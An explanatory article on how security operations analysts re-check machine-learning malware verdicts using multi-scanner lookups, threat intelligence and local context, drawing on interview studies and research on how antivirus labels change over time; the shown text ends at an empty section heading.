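# How security analysts re-check machine-learning verdicts with the tools they already use

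## How a machine-learning verdict reaches an analyst and what re-checking means

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that monitors an organization's computers and networks and investigates alerts from its security software. Some of that software follows written rules, and some uses models trained on large collections of harmful and harmless files to tell the two apart. Such a model outputs a machine-learning verdict, which is a label or a score, such as "malicious, 90%". Before acting on a verdict, analysts commonly look the file up in VirusTotal, a website that reports what many antivirus engines say about it, run the file on an isolated machine, or search their own organization's records. This step is re-verification when its purpose is to find out whether the verdict is right.

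Suppose a program called ReportSync.exe turns up in the Downloads folder of a laptop in an accounts department. The file is invented, but the steps it goes through are the ones commercial products use.

### From score to queue

The laptop runs an endpoint agent, a program that inspects files and watches what they do. *Malicious File*, an investigation guide that the software company Elastic publishes for users of its own agent, describes how the agent scans files when they are written to disk and programs when they run. The agent uses signatures, which are patterns of content typical of malware, and machine-learning models trained on hundreds of millions of executables. Elastic updates the models roughly once a month. The model returns a score between 0 and 1.

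A threshold turns that score into a yes or a no. In a real alert from November 2023, posted by a user in the Elastic forum thread *Getting crazy with nnotes.dll*, the threshold was 0.58. If ReportSync.exe scores 0.90, the agent raises an alert. At 0.41 it would raise none, and if the file were malicious, the agent would have missed it. Re-checking can't correct a missed detection because it starts from an alert. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) makes the general point that the tools generating the alerts limit the quality of everything downstream.

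A lower threshold would catch more malware and also flag more harmless files. *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, by Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues, reports an interview with a researcher who said that pushing false positives very low can mean losing many true detections.

Analysts should be wary of reading the 0.90 as a probability, although it looks like one. According to a reply in the *Getting crazy with nnotes.dll* thread, a higher score means a closer correlation with known malware, and the user has nothing further to investigate. The share of files with that score that are malicious also depends on how rare malware is among everything the agent scans.

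Sometimes the agent blocks a file before anyone has read the alert. Elastic has a separate rule for these cases, and Elastic's *Malicious File* (2024) gives their alerts low severity and a risk score of 21, compared with medium severity and a score of 47 for files that the agent detected but did not block. The analyst then has to decide whether to restore the blocked file, because a wrong verdict can keep someone from doing their work.

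The alert travels from the laptop to the security information and event management system (SIEM), which collects logs and alerts in one searchable place. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) traced this route in *99% False Positives* through interviews with 21 practitioners in seven SOCs. Security tools produce alerts, the SIEM combines related alerts with logs and background data, and a person judges whether the result describes something real. Many SOCs also use enrichment, which automatically attaches lookup results and context, so part of the checking may be finished before the analyst opens the case.

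The alert about ReportSync.exe now waits in a queue for triage. The survey *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) defines triage as assessing whether an alert is valid, how severe it is and what damage it could mean. Junior, "tier 1" analysts usually do this. The analyst can close the alert, escalate a harder case to a more experienced "tier 2" colleague, or contain the threat, for instance by cutting the laptop off from the network. Not every SOC has all of these options. An analyst at an outsourced provider told Alahmadi and colleagues that the team had no authority to shut down communications on a customer's network and could only notify the customer.

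Even when a verdict is correct, people may fail to act on it at this last stage. Alahmadi and colleagues recall the 2013 breach of the American retailer Target, in which a newly installed detection tool flagged the attackers' malware. Target's SOC in Bangalore saw the alarm and escalated it to Minneapolis, where no one acted on it. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had disabled that feature.

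### What a flagged file can turn out to be

ReportSync.exe may be malware, or it may be a small export tool that a contractor wrote for the accounts team and whose code happens to be packed like malware. In the second case, the verdict is a false positive, meaning that the model flagged a benign file as malicious.

ReportSync.exe could instead be a remote-control program of a type that intruders favor, which the company's own IT department installed to fix the laptop. Practitioners in the study by Alahmadi and colleagues had a separate term, "benign trigger", for an alert that fires as designed on activity that turns out to be legitimate. One of their examples was a signature that correctly identified vulnerable versions of Java every time, but flooded analysts with alerts because many companies knowingly run old Java.

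The file in the forum thread, a component of the commercial office program HCL Notes, was an example of this. Its alert carried high severity and a score of 1. A signature had correctly matched EICAR, a harmless test string that developers use to confirm that malware detection works, apparently because the HCL file contained a copy of it. The score of 1 did not necessarily come from the model, since some versions of the agent report 1.0 whenever a signature matches, whatever the model calculated. Anyone who read the score as the model's near-certainty would have misread the alert, so it makes sense to check which detector fired before checking anything else.

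With a signature, an analyst can compare the written condition with the file and see whether the signature fired as designed. A learned model has no written condition, so a false positive is harder to tell from a benign trigger for ReportSync.exe than for old Java. The distinction still matters because the two call for different evidence. If the model misclassified a harmless export tool, another scanner may well classify it correctly. If IT installed a remote-control program, other scanners may reasonably flag it too, and the analyst needs a work order from the company's own records to settle the case.

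Many published counts don't separate false positives from benign triggers. One practitioner interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues put false positives at 99% of alarms, and the researchers concluded that most of these were benign triggers. They based that conclusion on practitioners' accounts, not a count of alarms, and only two of the 20 people in an accompanying survey used machine-learning tools, so the 99% figure cannot serve as an error rate for models. For *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues collected alerts from a working SOC and gave attempted attacks their own class, alongside true attacks and benign triggers.

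### What the alert shows and what it leaves out

The analyst who opens the ReportSync.exe alert sees a label and, with many products, a score. Some tools add an explanation. Mink and colleagues showed their 18 interviewees four kinds: a confidence figure, highlighted features (such as the file's requests to a server that attackers are known to use), similar files with their classifications, and past attacks in which the same file appeared. Seven had seen confidence figures in tools they knew, and only three had seen highlighted features, so a bare number is probably more familiar to analysts. How much an analyst sees can also depend on what the customer has bought. Sophos, another security vendor, gives users of its more advanced product a report on how often its laboratory has seen the file, when it first and last saw it, and how the file's attributes compare with those of millions of known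 good and bad files.

All of this information concerns the file, and much less of it concerns what happened on this laptop. An endpoint alert normally includes the machine and the user account, and often the process that touched the file, but not the fact that the account belongs to a payroll clerk who never installs software, or that a contractor started work on Monday. A score also doesn't show whether ReportSync.exe has run, what it changed if it did, or whether any other organization has seen it.

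Such facts can decide a case. In Sophos' *example threat graph walkthrough*, a deep-learning model flags a file named 431.exe as ML/PE-A, a label that means nothing to someone unfamiliar with it. The file's reputation is uncertain, but its history on that machine makes it look bad. PowerShell, a Windows tool for running commands, had started with a deliberately obscured command line and then written 431.exe to a folder normally used for data. If the user's browser had downloaded the same file from a known supplier's website, the label could have been identical and the sensible interpretation quite different.

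Context can also show that suspicious activity is harmless. One practitioner told Alahmadi and colleagues about a large flow of outgoing connections from a customer to another company. After investigating for some time, the analysts discovered that the customer had recently bought that company, which they could not have learned from the traffic itself. A manager interviewed by Mink and colleagues compared a machine-learning alert to a car's "check engine light", which shows that something is wrong, but the owner has to find out what.

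### Re-verification, scoping and documentation

Analysts have four main ways to fill these gaps.

- A multi-scanner lookup queries a service such as VirusTotal for what many antivirus engines report about a file, address or domain.
- A threat-intelligence search compares the file, or the addresses it contacts, with shared or purchased information on known attacks.
- Sandbox detonation runs the file in an isolated system and records what it does.
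- A log query searches the organization's own records for what a host, user or file did.

Any of these counts as re-verification only if the tool differs from the one that produced the verdict and the analyst is using it to check whether the verdict is right, while the decision is still open. It isn't always clear whether a tool is different enough. In the Sophos walkthrough, a user can press a button to send the quarantined file to the vendor's laboratory, which returns a fuller analysis a couple of minutes later. But that analysis comes from the company whose model raised the alarm and includes more machine-learning analysis, so it is a weaker second opinion than one from a tool built by someone else on other data.

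The second condition separates re-verification from scoping and documentation, which use the same tools. Scoping means finding out how far an incident has spread once the analyst accepts that it is real. Documentation means gathering evidence for a decision already made, so that a manager, a customer or the next shift can follow it.

Elastic tells its users to investigate an alert first and to look for the extent of the compromise only if they confirm malicious activity. In its guide, both phases include much the same search. During triage, the analyst searches all hosts for the file's hash (a fingerprint computed from its contents) to see how common the file is. After confirmation, the analyst searches the environment again for other infected machines.

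From the start, other routines combine checking whether an attack happened with assessing the damage. *LEGION* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents that carry out security investigations, contains a 14-step workflow for alerts from the endpoint product CrowdStrike Falcon. An early step looks for password resets and other account changes that follow a compromise, before later steps gather much of the evidence on whether there was an attack, such as which processes ran on the device.

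An analyst can run the same VirusTotal query for different reasons. At five past ten, the analyst looks up the hash of ReportSync.exe because the score of 0.90 has not settled whether the file is malicious, which makes the query re-verification. Suppose instead that an obscured PowerShell command in the log had already convinced the analyst to isolate the laptop at ten. The same query would be scoping if the analyst ran it to learn which addresses the file contacts and then look for them on other machines. The analyst might also run it when the laptop is back in use and only the paperwork remains, to get a screenshot for the ticket. All three lookups use the same hash and return the same result, so they would look the same in VirusTotal's records.

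The three uses differ in whether a different result would have changed what the analyst did next. Query logs don't record this, so counting lookups overstates re-verification by including the other two uses. Counting can also understate it, because an analyst who reads a VirusTotal result that enrichment had already attached has re-checked the verdict without making a query. Interviewers can ask about purpose, but the answers depend on memory and on how people like to describe their own work. Recording the analyst's leaning before the check and the decision after it would give a cleaner measurement, but few SOCs have any reason to do this in the middle of a shift.

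### Finding errors or supplying confidence

Interview studies report that analysts usually investigate before they act. There are two rival accounts of what the checking is for.

On one account, re-checking is useful because it finds errors. Models make mistakes, and a tool that works differently will make different ones, so comparing the two exposes some of the wrong verdicts. If this is the main benefit, analysts' final decisions should sometimes differ from the model's verdicts, and these reversals should mostly be correct. The benefit shrinks when the model and the checking tool make the same mistake on the same file (a shared error).

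The other account holds that checking mainly gives analysts confidence. The analyst is already inclined to believe the model but will not isolate a colleague's laptop because of a number alone, and wants a reason they can understand and defend. Checking would then rarely reverse a verdict, but it would help analysts act sooner, or act at all. The risk is also different, because agreement from a tool with the same blind spot as the model makes the analyst more confident without making the verdict more likely to be right.

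One person can have both motives. The user in the *Getting crazy with nnotes.dll* thread had already solved the practical problem by adding an exception for the file, but wrote that they still had "a bad feeling" because nobody could say why the agent had flagged it. After learning about the test string, the same user wanted to know why Microsoft Defender, a different product, had not reacted. The user kept looking for a second opinion after making the decision, though one person on a support forum doesn't show how SOCs behave.

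For ReportSync.exe, both accounts predict the same query at five past ten, but they predict different next steps if VirusTotal returns no detections. An analyst who was looking for errors now has grounds to doubt the model and may close the alert. An analyst who wanted a reason to act still doesn't have one and will probably move on to the sandbox or the logs.

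## Field evidence that analysts check before they act

Whether an analyst would make that query at five past ten depends on working habits, and most of the evidence about those habits comes from interviews. Mink and colleagues asked people who use, build or manage security tools how they handle the output of models and written rules. Alahmadi and colleagues asked SOC staff how they decide whether an alarm is real. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, asked about large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Only Oesch, Bridges and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of the Usability of Machine Learning Based Tools*, watched analysts use machine-learning tools, on an artificial network where the analysts had almost nothing to check the tools against.

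### "Investigate before reacting"

M12, a security manager with 20 years' experience in the study by Mink and colleagues, had yet to find a tool whose alerts needed no investigation and said, "I don't know anyone who doesn't investigate before reacting." The researchers generalize from this that analysts usually verify a result by hand before acting on it.

A single remark is limited evidence. M12 was talking about security tools in general, not only those that use machine learning, and was describing what other people do. "Investigate" could mean anything from a glance at a log to a day's work, and it could include scoping as well as re-verification. The researchers quote M12 while discussing whether explanations of a model's reasoning would help analysts. They argue that an explanation is of little use if it doesn't fit into the investigation that analysts will carry out anyway.

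The sample also calls for some caution. The researchers recruited 18 people between November 2021 and September 2022, through personal contacts, social media and the freelance marketplace Upwork, and interviewed each for about an hour. Seven were managers and only two were analysts. The rest were security engineers, researchers, developers and one penetration tester, who attacks systems to find their weaknesses. Sixteen said they used security tools, but only four listed verifying and responding to alerts among their tasks. The researchers did not try to generalize from so few people.

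In an appendix, Mink and colleagues sorted what participants said about verification into 13 methods and counted how many people mentioned each. Seven mentioned comparing the results of several tools, seven mentioned examining network traffic, and five mentioned examining logs or memory from the affected machine. Five mentioned comparing the case with malicious activity reported by other organizations (a threat-intelligence search). One mentioned analyzing a suspicious file by studying its code or running it, and one mentioned searching online for what a result meant.

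The most common answer, given by ten people, was manual verification, which they didn't describe further. Seven mentioned trying the tool on other data, such as cases with known answers. This is a sensible way to test a model, but it doesn't establish whether a particular file is malicious. Two people judged a result by how much they trusted the tool's developer, which hardly counts as checking it.

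The appendix names no products, so it doesn't show how many of the 18 used VirusTotal or any other multi-scanner service. Fifteen people discussed verifying a model's output and eleven discussed verifying a rule's, but the counts for each method combine the two. The list includes only what people mentioned in an hour's conversation, so someone who didn't bring up sandbox detonation may still do it every day.

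Some participants could also imagine skipping the check. M13, another manager, liked confidence figures because a SOC could adopt a policy of manually investigating any alert with a model confidence below 70%. Under that policy, an alert like the one for ReportSync.exe would need no manual investigation if someone read its score of 0.90 as 90% certainty. M13 was suggesting this policy, not describing one in force, but the suggestion is hard to reconcile with the idea that everybody investigates everything. By contrast, R10, a researcher in the same study, said that a confidence of 72% makes security people nervous.

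Some wanted to keep a person involved more out of general caution than because they had seen models get things wrong. M18, a manager familiar with rule-based tools, had come to dislike automatic responses from reading science fiction and wanted a human to press the final button. Six of the 18 felt that models should not work alone. People who feel that way will probably say that they check, and many probably do, but their opinion is weak evidence that they still check at the end of a long shift.

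### How SOC staff settle an alarm

Alahmadi and colleagues give a fuller account of the work because they interviewed only people who worked in SOCs and asked them directly how they validate alarms. In the accompanying survey, 15 of the 20 respondents agreed that they often have to decide whether an automated system's alert is accurate, and nobody disagreed. Eighteen agreed that automated systems can't do detection and early analysis without a person. The researchers used the survey to choose topics for the interviews and claimed no statistical significance for it.

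The interviewees described a similar routine across SOCs. Analysts begin with the tools they trust. They check the SIEM or other systems to find out, for example, whether the activity is still going on and which processes were running on the server. One lead analyst wanted to see the network traffic that had set off a signature, because without it an analyst is "pretty blind" and can't confirm that anything bad happened. Encryption sometimes prevents this because the analyst can't read the traffic behind the alarm.

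Another lead analyst, B3, found no single source useful on its own. An alert from an intrusion detection system, which watches a network or a computer for signs of attack, became more convincing when alerts from other platforms supported it. A SIEM can make this comparison automatically, using correlation rules that analysts have written for the organization, so one tool's alert already has some confirmation from another before a person sees the alarm. Interviewees respected these alarms more than those from a single product, partly because they had designed the rules themselves.

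Much of the checking that interviewees described relied on knowledge of the customer or the organization more than on security products. One SOC had a customer who sold an item called a "drop table", which the interviewee assumed was a folding side table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers try to inject into websites, so every sale triggered an attack alert. Analysts in another SOC noticed a huge amount of unfamiliar network traffic, which the networking team sitting next to them couldn't identify either. It came from a new security tool that somebody had installed without telling the SOC. A third team learned to allow for a customer's working week after a lack of traffic on Fridays surprised them.

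To explain these cases, the analysts needed to know what the customer sold, what had changed on the network or when people went to work. A multi-scanner lookup would not have provided that information, and sometimes they could get it only by asking. For ReportSync.exe, that might mean phoning the accounts department.

B3 also said that 99% of alarms are false positives, "but we still have to look at them." An analyst in that position expects the alarm to be wrong and checks in case it's the rare one that matters. In the confidence account of re-checking, the analyst starts out expecting the alarm to be right. Both situations could easily arise in the same SOC, depending on how often a given tool has been right before.

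Analysts sometimes pass on an alarm without determining whether it is real. An engineer at an outsourced provider said that most analysts there were afraid not to raise alarms with the customer, so they raised many to be safe. When a provider can only notify the customer, fear of missing something encourages analysts to do so while they are still unsure. Some customers also make checking harder by classifying their network diagrams, so an analyst without the right clearance may never see the document that would explain an alarm. In a small in-house SOC, by contrast, an analyst can turn around and ask the manager sitting three feet away.

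Alahmadi and colleagues report that when an alarm's description is too poor to establish whether there was an attack, the uncertainty can lead analysts to take no action. An analyst may therefore check an alarm and then do nothing because the check was inconclusive. A study of only completed investigations would miss these cases.

These findings are good evidence that SOC staff are used to questioning alarms. They are less direct evidence about machine-learning verdicts, because the interviews dealt mainly with intrusion detection systems and SIEMs, and hardly anyone in the survey used machine-learning tools. *Malware Detection in Security Operation Centres*, a doctoral thesis (Alahmadi, 2019), appears to draw on the same survey and interviews, so it is not separate confirmation. Its date suggests that the material is from 2019 or earlier, when fewer SOCs used machine-learning models. The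 thesis adds that analysts considered approaches based on malware's behavior the most reliable, which may help explain why they so often want to know what a suspicious program did.

### Rules send analysts looking too

The opacity of machine learning may explain only part of the checking. A model gives no plain-language reason for flagging a file, so the analyst looks for one elsewhere. In the study by Mink and colleagues, 13 of the 18 participants thought machine-learning tools had poor usability, while two raised usability problems with rules.

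Rules can be baffling too. M17, a manager, said that when an alert comes from a signature nobody on the team understands, people look for whoever wrote it and ask what it means. Rule sets grow complicated, and the person reading an alert often didn't write the rule behind it. R11, a researcher, said that verifying a rule and verifying a model were "basically the same process", since both meant running the tool on historical data and looking for false positives.

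The practitioners Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed had similar complaints about commercial signatures. Vendors often keep the logic secret and supply a one-sentence description, so the analyst has to research the alarm to learn what it was supposed to detect. One incident responder found it hard to respect a product that doesn't show why it raised an alert. These complaints were about traditional tools, but analysts could make the same ones about machine-learning models.

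An analyst who checks a model's verdict doesn't necessarily distrust models in particular, since the same analyst may well check a rule in the same way. But every signature has an author, even if that person works for a vendor and can't be reached. A learned model has only developers, though one participant in the study by Mink and colleagues mentioned contacting a tool's developers about its classifications. Having no author to ask may lead analysts to seek outside evidence more often, but none of these interviews measured whether it does.

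### Six Navy analysts with nothing else to check

Oesch and colleagues watched six analysts from US Navy SOCs work at the National Cyber Range in Orlando, a testing center that imitates real networks. The Navy made this possible by supplying the analysts and paying for time at the range. Three of the analysts had a year's experience or less, and the most experienced had eight years. The researchers set up a network of roughly 1,000 addresses, with software that imitated people using email, social media and ordinary websites.

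The analysts tried two tools. One was a commercial product that extracted files from network traffic and classified them as benign or malicious. The researchers could not name it because of a confidentiality agreement. The other, a government tool called Situ, scored how unusual each connection on the network was. Unusual connections can be harmless, so Situ's scores did not show whether a connection was malicious.

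For each tool, the researchers staged a 75-minute attack. They planted a remote-control program on one machine, as if a user had opened a malicious email attachment, and used it to scan neighboring machines and download more malware. They then obtained an administrator's credentials, moved to another machine and copied data out. Each analyst talked through what they were doing while a researcher took notes.

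The file-scanning tool gave every file a score from 1 to 10 and a confidence level, which was always 100%. One analyst, A4, found this suspicious and asked, "Why trust this score?" A confidence level that never changes can't help analysts choose which files to examine more closely. However, only A4 is on record as objecting to it, and in the survey afterward, the group's comments on whether they would use the tool at work were overwhelmingly positive.

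The researchers also counted each analyst's conclusions. A false conclusion meant that the analyst believed they had found malicious activity when the activity was benign. With *fc* for an analyst's false conclusions and *tc* for the true ones, the false-conclusion rate was

*fc* / (*fc* + *tc*).

The six analysts' mean rate of false conclusions was 0.28 with the file-scanning tool and 0.57 with Situ. Individual rates ranged from 0 to 0.67 with the file-scanning tool and from 0.43 to 0.80 with Situ. The published figures work out to about 35 conclusions with Situ, about 20 of them false.

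These figures measure the analysts' errors, not the models' false-positive rates. An analyst could go wrong by believing a wrong verdict or by reading too much into a correct one. Two analysts drew no false conclusions with the file-scanning tool, which the researchers note was possible for anyone who stuck to the flagged files and didn't speculate about the rest of the attack. Analysts using Situ couldn't avoid errors this way, because they had to decide for themselves which unusual connections were malicious. Only one of them claimed to understand how Situ calculated its scores, even though the researchers had explained it beforehand.

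The analysts developed their own ways of questioning the scores. A4 paid attention to anomaly scores above a certain level but dismissed events that involved little data. A5 looked at which of Situ's underlying models had contributed most to a score. These were checks of a sort, but they relied only on the tool that had produced the scores, so they were not re-verification.

The range was air-gapped, meaning that it had no connection to outside networks, so the analysts could not have queried VirusTotal live from it. Their terminals gave them access to the interfaces of the two tools. Oesch and colleagues describe no sandbox, SIEM or other second source during the sessions, although they don't expressly rule out a lookup on a separate device. The analysts reported using tools such as automated malware analysis, network packet analyzers and SIEMs in their ordinary jobs.

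The false-conclusion rates come from people working without most of the tools they would normally use to check a result. Those tools might have caught the mistakes, but the researchers ran no session with them available, so there is nothing to compare the rates with. The study was exploratory and set out to find usability problems. For re-verification, it shows only that practicing analysts can draw wrong conclusions from a machine-learning tool when they have little else to use, and that experience did not obviously protect them. With Situ, the analyst with eight years' experience had a false-conclusion rate of 0.71, and one with two months' experience had a rate of 0.50.

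### Language models and the reviews people skip

SOCs have since begun to use language models, which changes what analysts have to check. Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organizations between January 2025 and April 2026. They spoke to seven analysts, nine security engineers, six managers or heads of security and three "red teamers", who attack their own side's systems to test them. This group was closer to daily SOC work than the one Mink and colleagues recruited. All had used language models, and most came from Western Europe.

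A language model can summarize a threat report, write a SIEM search or give an opinion on whether an alert is real. Only the last resembles a machine-learning verdict from a malware scanner. Correcting a clumsy summary is editing and has little to do with re-verification, but participants' general statements about checking "output" often covered both.

Most participants stressed that someone should verify a model's output before it takes effect, and they described keeping a person involved as established practice. E8, an engineer at an outsourced provider, said that experienced colleagues review the output and "manually cross-check it." Like M12, E8 was describing what other people do, and did not say what they check the output against.

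An example from M6, a SOC manager, shows why a check might need local records. A language model kept flagging the organization's nightly backups as suspicious. Large encrypted transfers at night do look like data theft, and the model had no information showing that these were scheduled. As with the drop table, anyone who knew the organization could explain the alert, but a second model without that knowledge might have repeated the mistake.

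Several participants wanted models to give reasons and sources so that people could verify their assessments. Others doubted that this would be enough. A4, an analyst (not the Navy's A4), warned that the citations are not always reliable, and E5, an engineer, had noticed that a model can produce a good argument for a wrong answer. An analyst persuaded by the model's own explanation has not consulted a second source, even if reading it felt like checking.

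A few practitioners admitted that they did not always verify the model's output. Participants attributed over-reliance to time pressure, fatigue, lack of expertise and getting used to a tool that usually works. They also suggested that analysts feel less responsible when an AI system contributes to a decision. They rated over-reliance the highest of the five risks they were asked about, ahead of fabricated model output.

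M6, a manager, described how it might happen. People find that a language model works in daily life, so they begin to use it in security operations, where it also works. Then one day "they skip the review, because it's easier, right?" They skip it again, and eventually the model is making more and more of the decisions, though nobody chose this. Thurner and colleagues separated what participants had experienced from what they anticipated, and appear to class this account as anticipated. M6 was warning about a plausible drift, not reporting something that had happened in their SOC.

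If M6 is right about the mechanism, interviews will tend to underestimate it, because people who have gradually lost a habit may honestly believe they still have it. The researchers also caution that participants may have overstated how thoroughly they validate the models' output. Although the researchers promised anonymity and said they would not evaluate participants' security practices, few professionals enjoy admitting that they accepted a verdict without checking it. The few admissions therefore deserve more weight than their number suggests, and the many statements of good practice deserve somewhat less.

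Some SOCs also leave out the human check on purpose. M1, head of security at a company with more than 150,000 employees, had already deployed a language-model application that automates parts of incident response. It triages "impossible traveler" alerts, which fire when one account logs in from two distant places implausibly close together in time. A1, an analyst, argued that acting late can be worse than acting wrongly, because an administrator can unlock a mistakenly locked account the next day, but A4 thought automated actions too risky. M12's rule about investigating before reacting may hold more strongly when a mistake would do serious harm than when the action does little harm and is easy to reverse, though this is an inference from a few people's arguments.

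An analyst can check an alarm from a malware scanner, but if a language model triages the alarm first and wrongly calls it harmless, the analyst may never open the case. Participants worried about this much more than about extra false alarms, and most wanted the models to err on the side of raising them. R2, a red teamer, reasoned that people could then make the final check. This assumes that people will still be checking, which M6 doubted.

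### Observed and reported checking

None of these studies counts how often analysts re-check machine-learning verdicts. Thurner and colleagues cite one study that did use activity records, in which Singh and colleagues analyzed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts in a single SOC sent to a language model over ten months. The analysts mostly used the model to make sense of things and gather context, but the query counts don't measure how often they verified its answers.

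The table sets out what each study covered. "Reported" means that participants described checking in an interview or survey.

| Study | Kind of verdict | Checking tools named | Observed or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mink and colleagues | Classifications by learned models and by rules | No products; categories include other security tools, threat-intelligence feeds, machine and network evidence, and file analysis | Reported |
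| Alahmadi and colleagues | Mostly alarms from intrusion detection systems and SIEMs | SIEM, logs, raw network traffic, knowledge of the customer, security blogs | Reported |
| Oesch and colleagues | A model's file scores and Situ's network anomaly scores | None beyond the two tools on trial | Researchers observed analysts using the tools, but describe no checking elsewhere |
| Thurner and colleagues | Language-model output, including assessments of alerts | No specific tool for the manual cross-check | Reported, with some practices and risks only anticipated |

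## Multi-scanner lookups and threat-intelligence searches

Analysts who want a second source for a verdict can start with a multi-scanner lookup or a threat-intelligence search. Both depend on somebody else having seen the file or address first, and neither examines what ReportSync.exe did on the laptop in the accounts department.

### Looking up ReportSync.exe

The lookup begins with the file's hash, which is a 64-character string if the tool uses the common SHA-256 method. Identical files always have the same hash, but changing a single byte produces a completely different one. The alert often includes the hash, and if it doesn't, the analyst can compute it with a one-line command on the laptop.

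The analyst pastes the hash into VirusTotal's search box. If anyone has submitted the same file before, VirusTotal returns a stored report, which starts with the number of engines that flagged the file, such as "5 of 70". Each engine's label for what it found appears below the count. Several labels that name the same malware family are more informative than generic ones like ML/PE-A. The report also gives the date when VirusTotal first received the file, and it may include notes from other users, for instance that the file arrived in a fake invoice. The analyst weighs this evidence and decides whether to isolate the laptop, close the alert or keep looking.

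Analysts can easily overlook the date of a file's last scan. *Maat* (2020), a study of how researchers label Android apps, gives an example of two apps whose VirusTotal reports dated from 2013. An analyst who gets an old report can ask VirusTotal to rescan its copy of the file.

### Searching for a hash and uploading a file

VirusTotal also lets users upload files, which discloses far more than looking up a hash, since a hash reveals almost nothing about a file's contents. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) explains that some vendors give VirusTotal a copy of their engine to run, while others receive the files through their own online services. The researchers found files for their study through a VirusTotal service that lists the latest submissions from users worldwide, with each file's hashes, type and scan results.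 People outside an analyst's company can therefore learn that a file exists soon after the analyst uploads it.

If ReportSync.exe is the contractor's export tool, it might contain a database password. If it is malware built for this one company, the attacker can search VirusTotal for its hash every morning. When a record appears, the attacker knows that somebody has found the file and may switch to other tools before the SOC has finished investigating. Companies that sell threat intelligence worry about this too. They typically vet their customers so that attackers can't readily see that someone has detected them, according to Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020), in *A different cup of TI?*

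Analysts can therefore search by hash routinely, but they should think carefully before uploading a file. If a SOC uses automatic enrichment or an AI assistant for lookups, it should find out whether these tools upload files that VirusTotal doesn't recognize.

### Why "5 of 70 engines" has no fixed meaning

Suppose 5 of 70 engines flag ReportSync.exe. There is no agreed rule for how many detections make a file malicious. Zhu and colleagues surveyed 115 academic papers that used VirusTotal, 93 of which explained how they turned the engines' results into a single label. In 50 papers, one detection was enough to call a file malicious, while four papers required detections from at least half of the engines. ReportSync.exe would count as malicious under the first rule but not the second. These are researchers' conventions, and a SOC may have its own.

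The count also changes from day to day. Zhu and colleagues selected 14,423 Windows files that users first submitted to VirusTotal on August 31, 2018. About half of them had a detection from at least one engine that day. The researchers had VirusTotal rescan every file daily for 13 months and analyzed the results from 65 engines.

The engines changed a label from benign to malicious, or the reverse, about 2.6 million times. More than two-thirds of these changes were part of brief glitches, in which an engine typically changed its label one day and changed it back the next. Most changes followed an update to the engine, but in 15% of cases an engine gave different labels on consecutive scans even though its version and update date were the same. The researchers couldn't explain why. In one episode, CrowdStrike's engine briefly changed its label on 3,739 files, apparently because VirusTotal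 runs several copies of each engine and not all of them were up to date.

How much this matters depends on the threshold. The table shows how many of the 14,423 files would have had a malicious verdict on some days and a benign one on others.

| Engines required to call a file malicious | Files whose verdict changed during the study |
|---|---|
| 1 | 41.6% |
| 2 | 3.1% |
| 40 | 30.2% |
| 50 | 45.0% |

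Requiring two engines instead of one removes most of the instability, because one engine's glitch can no longer decide the verdict. Zhu and colleagues point out that a stable verdict can still be wrong. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) examines why the accuracy of threshold rules fluctuates and concludes, more optimistically, that these simple rules can label Android apps accurately when used well.

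Five detections may also represent fewer than five independent verdicts. Zhu and colleagues compared the engines' label histories, including the timing of each change, and found that 16 of the 65 engines fell into five tight groups. Some groups are easy to explain because ZoneAlarm uses Kaspersky's engine, and AVG and Avast belong to the same company. The largest group contained GData, ESET-NOD32, BitDefender, Ad-Aware, Emsisoft and MicroWorld-eScan. On average, two engines in this group had nearly identical histories for 98% of the files. If the five engines that flagged ReportSync.exe all came from this group, the analyst might have little more than one independent verdict. Good engines that work independently will also agree on easy files, but the other 49 engines scanned the same files and did not match one another this closely.

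*Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) also reports how often one engine changed its label within a week of another engine making the same change. AegisLab, Arcabit, Comodo and F-Secure often followed other engines, while no single engine led all the rest. The paper describes this result as evidence that vendors widely copy one another's labels, but the same pattern would appear if two vendors received the same new sample a few days apart and analyzed it separately. The timing alone can't show whether a matching label is a copy, which adds nothing to the first, or the result of a separate analysis, which may add a good deal.

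The membership of these groups has probably changed since 2019. Nine engines joined VirusTotal and four left while Zhu and colleagues were collecting data. *Re-measuring the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines from Millions of Samples* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is a more recent and much larger study of label changes.

### When the engine count includes the original vendor

Many antivirus vendors use machine learning themselves, and the vendor whose verdict the analyst is checking may be one of the 70. The engines that Zhu and colleagues tested included Sophos, whose deep-learning model flagged 431.exe in the earlier walkthrough. If a Sophos product had raised the alert about ReportSync.exe, a Sophos detection on VirusTotal would be a second verdict from the same company, and the analyst should not count it.

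A vendor's engine on VirusTotal can also give a different verdict from the vendor's product on the laptop. Zhu and colleagues compared 36 vendors' desktop products with the same vendors' engines on VirusTotal, using two sets of malware they had made for the test. The two versions gave different verdicts on an average of 25% of the files in one set and 29% in the other. In general, the VirusTotal versions detected more malware and the desktop versions raised fewer false alarms. So if the vendor's engine on VirusTotal does not flag ReportSync.exe, that does not show that the vendor has withdrawn its verdict.

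Engines from unrelated companies can also make the same mistake. Zhu and colleagues tested files much like the contractor's packed export tool. They used two commercial tools to disguise the code of four known pieces of ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, producing 120 new malicious files. They did the same to a text editor and a small sorting program, producing 80 new harmless files. About three-quarters of the engines flagged at least one of the harmless files, and about a quarter flagged more than 70% of them. AVG, McAfee, Microsoft, Sophos and Symantec, which other researchers had treated as especially trustworthy, were among the engines that flagged most of the disguised files, whether harmful or not.

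The engines flagged almost none of the 156 ordinary programs that the researchers built without disguising the code. A threshold of between 2 and 15 engines worked well when the harmless files were undisguised. When they were disguised, the threshold had to be roughly 45 to 55 engines for at least 95% of the files called malicious to be malware, and it then missed about half of the malware. The test used only ransomware and two harmless originals, so its percentages don't apply directly to other files. But it does show that five engines could easily flag a harmless program because somebody had packed it.

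### Searching for an address or domain

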